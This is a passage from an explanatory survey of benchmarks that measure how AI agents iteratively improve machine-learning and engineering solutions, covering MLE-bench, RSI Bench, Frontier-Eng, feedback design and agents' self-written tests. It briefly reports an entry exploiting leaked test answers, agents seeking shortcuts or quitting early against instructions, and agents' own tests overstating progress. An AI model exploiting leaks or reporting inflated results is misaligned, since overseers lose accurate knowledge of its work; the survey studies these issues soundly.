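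Even a good validation set becomes less reliable as an agent keeps using it to choose between models. If an agent tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score probably reflects a little luck as well as the model's quality. A weak result on MLE-bench can therefore mean that the agent revised its solution badly, or that it revised sensibly in response to misleading validation scores, and there is no way to tell which from the medal count.

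In 2024, many agents didn't use the feedback available to them. Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always call the validation server, although the prompts encouraged it. GPT-4o produced a valid file in only about half of its runs.

### AIDE and the harnesses that stopped early

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three harnesses:

| Harness | Valid file | Better than the median competitor | Any medal |
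|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

AIDE, from Weco AI, is specialised for Kaggle competitions. It keeps a tree of solutions in which each new program branches off from an earlier one, so a failed change leaves the earlier version intact. After each program runs, AIDE prompts the model again to improve the score, until the 24 hours are up or the tree holds 500 solutions.

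OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose harnesses that give the model tools and let it decide when to stop. It often stopped early, sometimes within a few minutes, despite instructions to keep improving its solution for the full 24 hours. Chan and colleagues had even reworded the description of MLAB's final-answer tool to discourage the model from using it too soon.

AIDE and OpenHands produced valid files about equally often, so AIDE's advantage came from better predictions. Persistence is a plausible reason, but the harnesses differed in other ways. MLAB, for example, often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. Because AIDE controls whether work continues, its results are weak evidence of whether GPT-4o would have kept working on its own.

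Medal rates also varied by model. With AIDE, OpenAI's o1-preview earned medals in 16.9% of attempts, almost twice GPT-4o's rate, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned medals in 7.6% and Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0%.

Extra hardware made little difference to GPT-4o in AIDE, which scored 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, all within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second. Agents sometimes started jobs that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended some runs early.

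### One long run or several fresh ones

When Chan and colleagues extended GPT-4o's run from 24 to 100 hours and let AIDE's tree grow to 5,000 solutions, its score rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Most of the medals came in the first couple of hours. When they instead gave GPT-4o six separate 24-hour attempts at each competition and counted a success if any attempt earned a medal, its score rose to 17.0%, level with o1-preview's score for a single attempt. With eight attempts, o1-preview reached 34.1%.

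The measure for several attempts is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If an agent has made n attempts at a competition and c of them earned a medal, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one medal is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average of this value over all 75 competitions. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at one competition and wins a medal in four. The competition's value is then 25% for k = 1 and 96% for k = 8. If the agent never wins a medal in a competition, the value is 0% for any k.

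The rise to 34.1% thus reflects how much o1-preview's results varied between attempts. It won about 13 medals in a typical pass through the benchmark, but to average 34.1% with eight attempts, it must have won a medal at least once in 26 or more of the 75 competitions.

These results appear to favour fresh attempts over longer runs. Six attempts take 144 hours in total, compared with 100 for the single long run, but the advantage remains when the times are nearly equal. Under pass@k, each further attempt adds no more than the one before, so GPT-4o's score with four attempts must be at least 13.7%, the value on a straight line between its scores with one attempt (8.7%) and six (17.0%). Four attempts take 96 hours, and the single 100-hour run scored 11.8%.

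The comparison is unfair to the long run, though, because pass@k picks the best attempt by its hidden grade. Someone using the agent on a new problem would have six files and no answers to check them against. If they chose one at random, their chance of a medal would be back at 8.7%. During the long run, AIDE had to choose its best solution without seeing the hidden grade. When Chan and colleagues graded its choice every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one. A fairer test would use the same selection method in both cases, either the hidden grade or the agent's own validation score.

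Starting again may still have helped, because Chan and colleagues observed that agents did well where a familiar approach was enough but had trouble recovering from mistakes. An agent that commits to a poor approach early may spend the remaining hours refining it, while a new attempt can begin with a different one. But each new attempt also included up to 24 hours of revision, so the experiment compares several short searches with one long search rather than comparing revising with guessing.

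### The leaderboard since 2024

Scores have risen much higher since then. OpenAI keeps the official leaderboard in the *MLE-Bench* GitHub repository. As of April 2026, the top entry was Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and earned medals in 77.8% of attempts. The leaderboard marks this entry for known leakage, which means its developers acknowledged that the agent uses test answers the benchmark accidentally exposes.

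In one competition, which asks for predictions of which online requests for a free pizza succeed, a field in the data reveals the outcome. OpenAI lists leaks in three other competitions, two of which make a perfect or nearly perfect score trivial. These four competitions are worth at most 5.3 percentage points, so the listed leaks can't explain most of Disarray's 16.4-point lead over the best unmarked entries. OpenAI has left the faults in place for now so that old and new scores stay comparable, and plans to fix them in a second version of the benchmark.

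The best unmarked entries are MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which both score 61.3% and rely mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The newest entry dates from February 2026, so the leaderboard doesn't show how models from late 2026 would do.

Much of the progress came from harnesses. With o1-preview, a newer harness called R&D-Agent scored 22.4%, compared with 17.1% for AIDE's entry with the same model. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Baidu whose harness had a larger effect. The harness has several agents write a varied pool of first solutions, divides the pool into groups, recombines and alters the programs within each group, and occasionally lets the groups exchange programs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it earned medals in 43.6% of attempts and produced valid files in 96.9%. Two months later, version 2.0 scored 59.6% with the same model.

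How much a longer run helps also seems to depend on the harness. PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24, a larger gain than GPT-4o made in AIDE with 76 extra hours. Both PiEvolve scores count unfinished runs as failures, which may distort the difference between them. MLEvolve reached the same 61.3% in 12 hours.

The solutions to these competitions are public, so contamination is a concern, as it is for SWE-bench. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found no sign that it had raised GPT-4o's score. The model scored no higher on competitions whose web pages and discussions seemed more familiar to it, and its score barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, when they rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. They could not test later models, which were trained after the same material had been public for longer.

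Some published results aren't directly comparable with the others. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 85.7% of competitions, but this means six out of seven, all from the easier competitions and each run only once. The best earlier agents won five. EurekAgent's design also includes a grading service that gives the agent official scores while it works. If the service worked this way in the MLE-bench runs, the agent had feedback that MLE-bench withholds.

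Success on Kaggle competitions doesn't necessarily carry over to other machine-learning work, either. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE, R&D-Agent and ML-Master, another harness from the leaderboard, on medical imaging competitions, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile compared with human experts. The paper attributes the failures to gaps in medical knowledge and in engineering.

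### RSI Bench: improving a working baseline

MLE-bench agents start without a solution, but other machine-learning engineering benchmarks supply one, as AlgoTune and Accelerate Bench do for tasks that measure speed. MLAgentBench, an early example and the source of the MLAB harness, measured how often an agent improved a simple baseline by at least 10%. In RE-Bench, which the testing organisation METR describes in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, agents and human experts worked on seven research problems under the same conditions. Each problem had a starting solution and a way to score progress.

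The largest recent example is RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on December 2, 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could improve the process that produces their successors. (*RSIBench-Data* (2026) is a different benchmark that covers only research on training data.) About 60 researchers contributed RSI Bench's 45 tasks, which come from ten areas of AI development (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). The tasks include choosing training data, designing model architectures and making finished models run more efficiently. An agent that succeeds at a task has improved part of the process of developing AI systems, but its own weights and harness stay the same.

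Every task supplies code, data, models and a working baseline. The agent also gets a validation script, which it can run as often as it likes to check its progress. It can use up to 12 H100-hours of computing, such as twelve hours on one H100 (a data-centre chip) or three hours on four. The attempt ends when the agent stops or the time runs out. The agent then submits its method, a recipe for reproducing it and a written summary, and the evaluator scores the submission on a hidden test.

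The score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes. In Yi and Gosai's example, the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, which closes 71% of the gap. A valid submission that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100, while an invalid one gets zero, so an agent scores higher for submitting something unusable than for making the solution worse. Each model's published score is the average over three attempts at every task.

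Yi and Gosai tested 13 models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 25% to 26%. Grok 4.7 scored lowest, at 4.7%, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI模型要实现自我改进？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the magazine *Wired*. With 45 tasks and three attempts at each, the 2.3-point gap between the top two models may well be noise.

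The top result closes about a third of the gap. 凤凰网科技 describes this as a performance improvement of about a third, but the share of the gap closed is different from the percentage gain over the baseline. In the example above, the agent's version closes 71% of the gap by solving almost seven times as many problems as the baseline.

The weakest results were in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, where no model averaged more than 6.2%. This may be partly because of how the benchmark defines a perfect result. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as one example, where loss measures the errors in a model's predictions. No language model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every next word. If the baseline loss were 3.0 and the best achievable loss were 2.5, an agent that lowered the loss to 2.8 would make 40% of the possible improvement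 but close less than 7% of the gap to zero.

Scale AI's selection of hard tasks also lowered scores. Before it accepted a task, four leading agents attempted it three times each, and reviewers checked that it was still hard for the best models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much of everyday AI research an agent can do, and better suited to comparing models and tracking progress. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which came out only about a month earlier.

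Yi and Gosai report that agents failed partly because they stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. MLAB and OpenHands also stopped early in 2024, with much weaker models. Gosai told *Wired* that models now handle long tasks well when the goal is clear, but often give up on open-ended research questions. Yi and Gosai ran each model in a single harness, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gap would close if the agents simply kept working. An obvious experiment would be to run the same models in a harness that keeps prompting them until the budget runs out, as AIDE does.

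*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) has a similar design with a stricter final step. In each of ten tasks, the agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm that trains a model. During that time, it can check a proxy metric, which takes little compute and roughly approximates the final score, any number of times. The agent submits only the code, which the evaluator runs from scratch on a fixed budget before scoring the resulting model. The agent therefore gets no credit for a model that happened to train well during the run unless the algorithm can produce a good one again.

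### What each design can show about iteration

MLE-bench and RSI Bench both give an agent hours to experiment and grade the result on hidden data, but they support different conclusions about how well the agent improves its own work.

| | MLE-bench | RSI Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting solution | none | a working baseline |
| Feedback from the benchmark | whether the file is valid | a validation script, without limit |
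| Budget for one attempt | 24 hours with one A10 GPU | up to 12 H100-hours |
| What the agent hands in | predictions | a method and a recipe to reproduce it |
| Grade for one attempt | medal or no medal | share of the gap closed |
| Published score | share of attempts with a medal | average of three attempts per task |

MLE-bench provides no starting solution, so it has no score for the agent's work before revision. A medal may have come from the first program that ran or from the two-hundredth revision, and researchers need a record of the run to tell which. Li, Wu and colleagues published one for a Kaggle competition on predicting which credit-card customers will fail to pay. They fixed the model and its settings and let their agent change only the features, the quantities it calculates from each customer's history. The first version scored 0.7951. The score rose to 0.7964 after seven rounds,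 0.7969 after 35 and 0.7981 after 53, a total gain of 0.003.

Medals also hide progress that doesn't cross a threshold. In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent that climbs from 1,500th place to 250th gets no medal, while one that climbs from 210th to 190th gets one.

On RSI Bench, a score above zero means the agent improved on a known starting solution, and small improvements count. The published score is an average, so a model can't get a high score from one lucky attempt out of three, as it could under pass@k. The agent doesn't have to build its own validation set, so a low score is less likely to come from poor measurement, though this can still happen if a change helps on the validation data but not on the hidden test.

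But a positive score doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from its experiments. An agent might recognise an outdated training method in the baseline, replace it with a better one from the research literature, and submit the result without ever running the validation script. As on SWE-bench, it would score the same as an agent that reached the same solution through many rounds of testing.

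MLE-bench awards medals by comparing the agent with people who worked on the same problem. RSI Bench instead compares agents with a baseline and a theoretical limit, so 29.7% could be close to or far below what a skilled researcher would achieve with 12 H100-hours.

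## What scores, error messages and constraint checks tell an agent

How well an agent can revise its work depends partly on the feedback it gets after each attempt, and it can waste attempts by inferring too much from that feedback. MLE-bench returns only the result of a validity check, while Accelerate Bench also reports runtimes and the step at which a program failed. *HeuriGym* (2025), in which models write programs for scheduling and similar problems, returns an execution trace, the result of a constraint check and a score. It computes these on about five practice cases and withholds a larger set for the final evaluation. OPT-BENCH uses the same three kinds of feedback.

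### One charging profile, three signals

One task in *Frontier-Eng* is to charge a lithium-ion battery cell as fast as possible without damaging it. The agent writes a charging profile, which lists the currents to use and the charge levels at which to switch between them. A higher current saves time but heats the cell, raises its voltage and can cause plating, where metallic lithium builds up on an electrode. A simulator runs the profile and checks it against hard safety limits. If the profile stays within them, its score combines charging time, wear, peak temperature and voltage. The cautious four-stage profile that the agent starts with scores 71.3.

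Suppose an agent makes three attempts, with invented messages and numbers:

1. The agent writes a profile with six currents but only four switch points, although six stages need five. The program crashes, and the error trace points to the line that looks up the fifth switch point. The agent now knows where the program stopped. It has learned nothing about whether six stages charge the cell well, because the simulation never started.
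2. The agent adds the missing switch point. The simulation runs, but in the third stage the voltage reaches 4.25 volts and the limit is 4.20. The profile is infeasible and gets no score. If the evaluator returns only the word "infeasible", the cause could equally be heat, plating or wear. If it returns the voltage and the stage, the agent can lower the third current.
3. The agent lowers that current, and the profile passes every check and scores 84. It is clearly better than the starting profile, but the agent can't see which of the six currents brought the gain or which one to change next.

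| Signal | What the evaluator computes | What the agent reads | What the agent can infer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar metric | the quality of a feasible solution | a number | which of two attempts is better | noise, or several causes behind one number |
| Error trace | whether the program runs to the end | an error message and a line of code | where the program stopped | the mistake may lie in an earlier line |
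| Constraint check | whether the solution obeys the rules tested | one bit, or the broken rule and the size of the breach | whether the attempt counts, and sometimes what to repair | a pass covers only the rules and cases tested |

### Scores rank attempts but give no direction

*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between non-directional and directional feedback. A customer's comment that the temperature of a coffee "is not quite right" is non-directional, because it identifies the problem but not the remedy. "Too hot" is directional, because it also gives the direction of the change, though not its size. A bare score, such as four out of ten, contains even less information than the non-directional comment.

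They tested the difference on functions of two numbers, where a language model had to find the lowest point without seeing the formula. One was the Booth function:

J(x, y) = (x + 2y − 7)² + (2x + y − 5)²

The lowest value of J is 0, at x = 1 and y = 3. Suppose the model guesses x = 4 and y = 4, where J is 25 + 49 = 74. With score-only feedback, it receives −74, because higher scores are better. With non-directional feedback, it also learns to change x. With directional feedback, it receives the gradient of the score, (−38, −34), so it learns that lowering either number will help and that lowering x will help slightly more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 optimised best with directional feedback. Today's models are far stronger, but they still can't tell from a single score which way to change x and y.

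However, an agent can work out a direction from several scores. If two attempts differ by one change, comparing their scores shows whether it helped. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues built a component that compares past attempts in this way and writes a suggestion for the next one. A charging profile with six currents and five switch points has 11 numbers, so testing each of them once uses 11 attempts from the budget. Even then, the result can be wrong if changes depend on each other, as they did in the quantum simulator on Accelerate Bench.

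Many scores also combine several goals. In another *Frontier-Eng* task, the agent writes a control policy for a data centre's computing jobs, cooling and battery. The score is an average over four weather and energy scenarios, and each scenario contributes

max(0, 100 × √(0.85 × carbon saved + 0.15 × water saved) − 5 × jobs dropped − 0.5 × jobs overdue)

where the savings are fractions of what a policy that does nothing would use. A policy that cuts carbon by 10% in every scenario, saves no water and drops no jobs scores 29. A policy that cuts carbon by 18% but drops two jobs per scenario also scores 29. The first policy needs larger savings and the second needs better scheduling, but an agent that reads only the total can't tell them apart. The floor at zero causes a similar problem, since a policy that narrowly misses a positive score looks the same as a disastrous one.

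Noise makes small differences in score unreliable. Suppose an agent tests a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% on 50 random questions. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and for the difference between two such measurements it is about 10 points. An agent that keeps a change because accuracy rose from 60% to 64% may well be responding to noise. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the noise in the comparison. Where *Frontier-Eng* uses random simulations, it averages repeated runs with fixed random seeds, so that every solution faces the same draws.

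### Error traces and longer records

An error trace is often enough to repair a crash. It is less useful when the mistake happens before the crash, for example when one function returns an empty list and another fails trying to read it. Some mistakes leave no error trace. The agent on Accelerate Bench that optimised an unused multiplication routine got no error message, because the program ran fine without the new code.

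In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models received runtime errors and details of failed tests as they worked on 32 programming problems that models had often failed. All four solved more problems than they had with a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved consistently from round to round, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

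An execution trace is a longer record of what a program did, including its intermediate steps, and it exists even when nothing crashes. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, measured what such records are worth. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the harness around a model that classifies text, for example by predicting a disease from a list of symptoms. The agent could always read the scores and code of earlier versions, and the researchers varied what else it could read:

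| Added to the scores and code | Median accuracy of the harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| summaries written by a language model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| full execution traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The traces raised the median by about 15 points, while the summaries made almost no difference. A model that writes a summary has to choose which details to include before anyone knows which will matter. In the largest setting, a single evaluation produced up to 10 million tokens of traces, far more than a model can read at once, so Lee and colleagues stored the traces as files and let the agent search them. In their most demanding setting, the agent opened a median of 82 files before each proposal.

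A similar experiment found a much smaller effect. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had Claude Code improve harnesses for accuracy, safety and cost in ten areas, including mathematics and database queries. When they replaced the traces with scores, the average result fell from 0.611 to 0.604 and the safety score from 0.781 to 0.754. They interpret this as confirming that traces contain useful extra information. But with 50 test examples in each area, a drop of 0.007 is only three or four examples out of 500. Their agent also received written advice on each area, including common failures, so it probably had less to learn from the traces.

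### What a constraint check leaves open

If c₁(x) is 1 when solution x obeys the first rule and 0 when it doesn't, and so on for m rules, then its feasibility is

v(x) = c₁(x) × c₂(x) × … × cₘ(x)

When the validity score v is zero, an agent that sees only v knows that at least one constraint was broken, but not which. The battery task limits voltage, temperature, plating and wear, so the message "infeasible" could mean any of 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations of broken constraints. A list of the broken constraints tells the agent which combination occurred. If the evaluator stops at the first broken constraint, the agent may fix the voltage and learn only on its next attempt that the cell also overheats.

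The size of the breach also matters. Although both have v = 0, a profile that exceeds the voltage limit by 0.05 volts may need only a small correction, whereas one that exceeds it by a full volt probably needs a new design.

A passed check can be misleading too, especially if the agent wrote the check itself from a description of the problem. *VERAS* (2026), a system for operations research (planning problems with an objective and a list of constraints), distinguishes a solution with a known violation, which the agent repairs, from one that has been through only some of the necessary checks, which the agent tests further. The agent works on the objective only when there is good enough evidence that the solution meets the constraints. Without this distinction, an agent could spend many attempts improving a plan that breaks an untested rule.

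*Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) also sets an order for repairs. Its harness identifies the stage at which most test cases fail and writes instructions for that stage. If programs produce no output, the agent must fix that first. If they run but violate constraints, the agent must restore feasibility and ignore the objective value for that round. The instructions also say that a few passing cases do not prove the algorithm correct, since those cases may never reach the faulty part of the code.

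An agent that always keeps a safe distance from the limits will do badly on some tasks. In battery charging, for example, the fastest safe profile runs close to the voltage and temperature limits, and an agent may have to exceed them a few times to find out where they are.

### Frontier-Eng: 47 engineering tasks

*Frontier-Eng*, from Einsia AI's Navers Lab, applies this kind of feedback to 47 tasks. Ten concern computing and quantum circuits, nine operations research, eight robotics and energy systems, ten optics and communications, and ten physical science and engineering design. The tasks range from writing a faster encryption program to reducing the weight of a steel tower. Experts wrote some new tasks, and the rest come from engineering competitions, academic benchmarks, university courses and industrial simulators.

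Every task in Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026) has a clear specification, a file the agent may edit, a runnable evaluator, and a starting solution that the benchmark's maintainers have confirmed is feasible. The evaluators include physics simulators, structural analysis programs and comparisons with trusted software, and their code and physical parameters stay fixed throughout. According to the paper, no language model judges the solutions. An infeasible attempt uses one step of the budget.

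In the main experiment, each model had 100 steps per task in OpenEvolve, one of the open-source successors to AlphaEvolve. The results cover nine models, one more than the abstract mentions, because they include the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Task scores are in different units, such as kilograms and megabits per second, so the main result is each model's average rank across tasks. Einsia AI lists GPT-5.4 first with 3.54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63, GLM-5 with 4.34 and DeepSeek V3.2 with 4.76. The other four on its list ranged from 5.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 6.71 for Qwen3 Coder Next, with Grok 4.20 and Seed 2.0 Pro in between.

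The order at the top of the ranking is not reliable. GPT-5.4's average rank was 5.68 in its original run and 3.54 in a complete rerun under the same protocol. The published ranking uses the rerun, and GPT-5.4's lead over Claude there is 0.09, far smaller than the difference between its own two runs.

GPT-5.4's results were also uneven. It had or shared the best score on 24 tasks, but on seven others it finished with the score it started with. On one of those seven, writing a program that manages a computer's memory, it stayed at 28 points while Claude reached 96. On a task to predict protein measurements in single cells from their gene activity, GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1, while seven other models stayed at the starting score of 0.547. Biological measurements are noisy, so the perfect score seems more likely to reflect a weakness in the evaluator than perfect predictions.

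### Large rewrites, small edits and parallel runs

*Frontier-Eng* also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with three search methods. A search method determines which earlier attempts a model sees and builds on. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve keep a population of solutions and develop the promising ones. ShinkaEvolve is designed to need fewer samples. ABMCTS explores a branching tree of solutions.

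| Search method | Median gain, Claude Opus 4.6 | Median gain, GPT-OSS-120B | Tasks won by Claude, GPT-OSS and tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMCTS | 61.6% | 50.4% | 26, 20, 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 73.3% | 58.9% | 30, 13, 4 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 72.9% | 68.3% | 29, 13, 5 |

Claude won more tasks than GPT-OSS-120B with every method. The choice of method mattered more for GPT-OSS-120B, whose median gain varied by 18 points across methods, compared with 12 for Claude. In all six combinations of model and method, the typical run made at least 89% of its total improvement in the first quarter of the steps.

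On the battery task, OpenEvolve worked best. With it, Claude soon replaced the four-stage starting profile with a six-stage one that used higher currents, reasoning that a nearly empty cell has voltage to spare. This run finished with 120.8 points, against 113.5 with ABMCTS. Runs with ShinkaEvolve reached only 87.6. They kept adjusting the switch points of the cautious starting profile and never raised its currents. Each small adjustment could raise the score a little, so nothing in the feedback indicated that a much better profile existed. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 scored highest on this task with 122.0 and Qwen3 Coder Next lowest with 89.8.

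GPT-OSS-120B did better on the memory manager when it worked in small steps. With OpenEvolve, it tried to rewrite the whole program at once, produced faulty or simplistic versions, and got no higher than 53 points. It reached 86 with ShinkaEvolve, where it built the same kind of design piece by piece. Claude scored 97 with either method.

The last experiment compared one long run with several shorter ones. GPT-OSS-120B had a total of 256 steps on each of ten tasks, either in a single run or divided among parallel runs that could not see each other's attempts. Each arrangement's score was the best solution from any of its runs, relative to the best result from any arrangement. The single run scored 1.00. Two runs of 128 steps and four runs of 64 both scored 0.99, eight runs of 32 scored 0.97, and sixteen runs of 16 scored 0.91.

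*Frontier-Eng* concludes that depth matters more than width, but its figures support this mainly for very short runs. Dividing the budget among four runs lowered performance by only about 1% and would let the work finish in roughly a quarter of the time. The experiment also covered only ten tasks and one model. In MLE-bench, six fresh attempts beat one long run, but the best attempt was chosen using the hidden grade. Keeping the best of several runs in *Frontier-Eng* requires no hidden information, because the agent sees the scores that decide the result. All of the *Frontier-Eng* runs used feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feedback itself contributed. Improvements also become rarer and smaller as a run goes on, which limits the gains from additional depth.

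### How much evidence to show at once

Even when the kind of feedback is fixed, the amount a model reads before each revision can vary. Nie and colleagues (2026) varied two settings that control this amount. The credit horizon is the number of steps of an attempt that the model sees, and the batch size is the number of separate attempts or examples it sees together.

In a test of the credit horizon, a model wrote programs to play eight Atari games and revised them either after every move and its immediate reward or after a longer stretch of play. Revising after longer stretches gave better results in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while revising after every move did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest. In Space Invaders, the reward for a shot comes some time after the player fires it, so a record of one move can miss the connection. In Freeway, frequent revision seems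 to have helped more than seeing a longer stretch of play.

Batch size had no consistent effect either. On eight sets of difficult reasoning questions, a model revised a prompt after seeing each batch of 1, 3 or 5 worked examples, with the same number of revisions for each batch size. Batches of 1 and 3 each gave the best accuracy on new questions in three sets, and batches of 5 did in two. On film recommendations, accuracy was 88.9% with batches of 1, 68.3% with batches of 3 and 81.0% with batches of 5. Progress was often faster at first with larger batches, but could then level off.

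Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices together while a model rewrote the harness of an agent that does command-line tasks. On the TBLite benchmark, the best combination was a single-file starting harness, a batch of five tasks and a horizon of half of each trace, which scored 0.80. Changing only the starting harness lowered the score to as little as 0.33, changing only the horizon to 0.40, and changing only the batch size to 0.47. These differences overstate the effects because they are measured from the highest-scoring combination, which may have been partly lucky. Each score also comes from only 15 tasks, so one task changes it by almost 0.07. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same changes moved the score by only 0.07 to 0.13.

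Batch size and horizon compete for space in the model's context. If the model sees B tasks with L steps each, the number of tokens is roughly

C ≈ c_code + B × (c_task + c_step × L)

where c_code is the length of the harness, c_task the fixed text for each task, such as its instructions, and c_step the length of one logged step. On TBLite, a horizon of about eight steps worked well, which was two-thirds of the ratio c_task / c_step. The instructions for software tasks in DeepSWE are much longer relative to each step, so the same fraction gave a horizon of about 51 steps.

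At each of five context sizes on DeepSWE, the rule picked a combination that scored within 0.008 of the best of the three tested. Always using the longest horizon scored 0.029 below the best on average, so the rule's advantage was small in absolute terms. The rule was less accurate in the other direction, with the fraction set on DeepSWE and applied to TBLite, where it fell short by 0.038 on average. At one context size on TBLite, a 31-step horizon scored 0.626 and an eight-step horizon scored 0.441. The study did not vary the design of the feedback, so it shows how much the quantity of evidence can matter but not which kind is best.

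### When the feedback is wrong

All of this assumes that the evaluator is right. SWE-bench's narrow tests can make a final grade wrong, but a faulty evaluator does more harm during a run, because an agent that reads "failed" after a correct attempt may abandon a good solution or remember a false lesson.

Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, found this problem while testing agents that keep a playbook of lessons from one task to the next. The method had helped on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks resemble each other, but it brought no consistent improvement on Toolathlon, whose tasks require tools and are harder and more varied. To look for reasons, Hu ran an automated audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed, comparing the benchmark's internal files with records of what the agents did.

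All 74 audit reports described problems with the benchmark, and 35 also gave good evidence of mistakes by the agent. The other 39 contained no such mistake for an agent to learn from. Hu selected the tasks because agents often failed them, so the audit doesn't show what share of Toolathlon is faulty. The problems in the tasks also may not have caused every failure. These findings are one possible reason the playbooks didn't help, but the experiment couldn't establish the cause.

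### Tests that agents write for themselves

Often there is no evaluator, and the agent has to produce its own feedback. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) includes criticism from a language model in its scale of feedback types, and the critic can be the same model that wrote the answer. *Self-Refine* showed the weakness of self-criticism in mathematics, where ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own solutions. The agent can also write and run tests, which give it real results, but only for the cases it thought to include.

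*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) examined how good such tests are. A model has to build an AI agent for a business, for example one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The model can explore the company's data and software and question a simulated customer, who reveals the detailed requirements only when asked. In the standard harness, the model then writes its own evaluation, with test cases, a metric and a scoring script, and keeps a new version of its agent only if the score rises. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on new data.

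Each model builds an agent three times for each of seven tasks. For every hidden test case, the main score counts the lowest result among the three builds, so a good build can't make up for an unreliable one. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came first with 59.1%.

The models' own tests were too easy. In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the agent reached a nearly perfect score on its own evaluation, on average by round 2.5, where round 1 comes before any revision. In 26 builds the first version already scored at least 0.99, which left almost no room for the score to rise. The evaluations had a median of 7.5 test cases. With eight pass-or-fail cases, one case changes the score by 12.5 percentage points, and rare problems are unlikely to appear.

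Missed requirements may be part of the reason, since a model is unlikely to test for a rule that its questions didn't cover. Claude Opus 5 got 65% of the requirements from the simulated customer, the most of any model, while human participants got 83%.

Srivastava and colleagues also graded intermediate versions of 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 on the hidden tests, choosing builds that had not reached the top score immediately. Scores on the model's own tests usually moved in the same direction as the hidden scores but greatly overstated the progress. Both scores changed in 11 revisions, and they moved in the same direction in ten of them. In another six revisions, the model's own score rose while the hidden score stayed the same. The average gain per build was 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 on the hidden ones. For the airline customer-service agent, the gains were 37.4 and 6.0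 points.

Telling the models to write tests and improve their agents had no detectable effect on the final result. In the standard harness, the average change was −9.4 points for Claude Opus 5, −2.7 for Opus 4.8 and +2.0 for GPT-5.5. Results varied widely from build to build, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.8 ran from −15.7 to +10.4. The experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the 3.2 points measured on the hidden tests.

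## OPT-BENCH and its two kinds of task

Most of the benchmarks described so far give an agent feedback and grade what it produces. OPT-BENCH also runs each model without a record of its earlier attempts, and counts how often the record leads to a better solution. It has 20 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, in which the agent edits a script that trains a model, and ten classic computer science problems, in which the agent writes the answer directly. Li and colleagues tested nine models in 2025 and 19 in the extended 2026 version.

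### Scripts and direct answers

The Kaggle tasks include forecasting bike-share demand, predicting the age of crabs and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They are small enough to run on four processor cores without a GPU. The agent receives a description of the task, the data, the metric and a working script. For comparison, Li and colleagues use a gold-medal solution from each competition's leaderboard.

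AIDE, the Kaggle harness that did well on MLE-bench, drafted each starting script in ten steps. Four experts then corrected the best result for each task and adjusted it to leave room for improvement. The scripts may not be especially weak, since AIDE had already done fairly well on some of the same competitions. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, tested it with GPT-4 Turbo on 11 of the 20, where it beat an average of 54% of human competitors, ranging from 13% to 92%.

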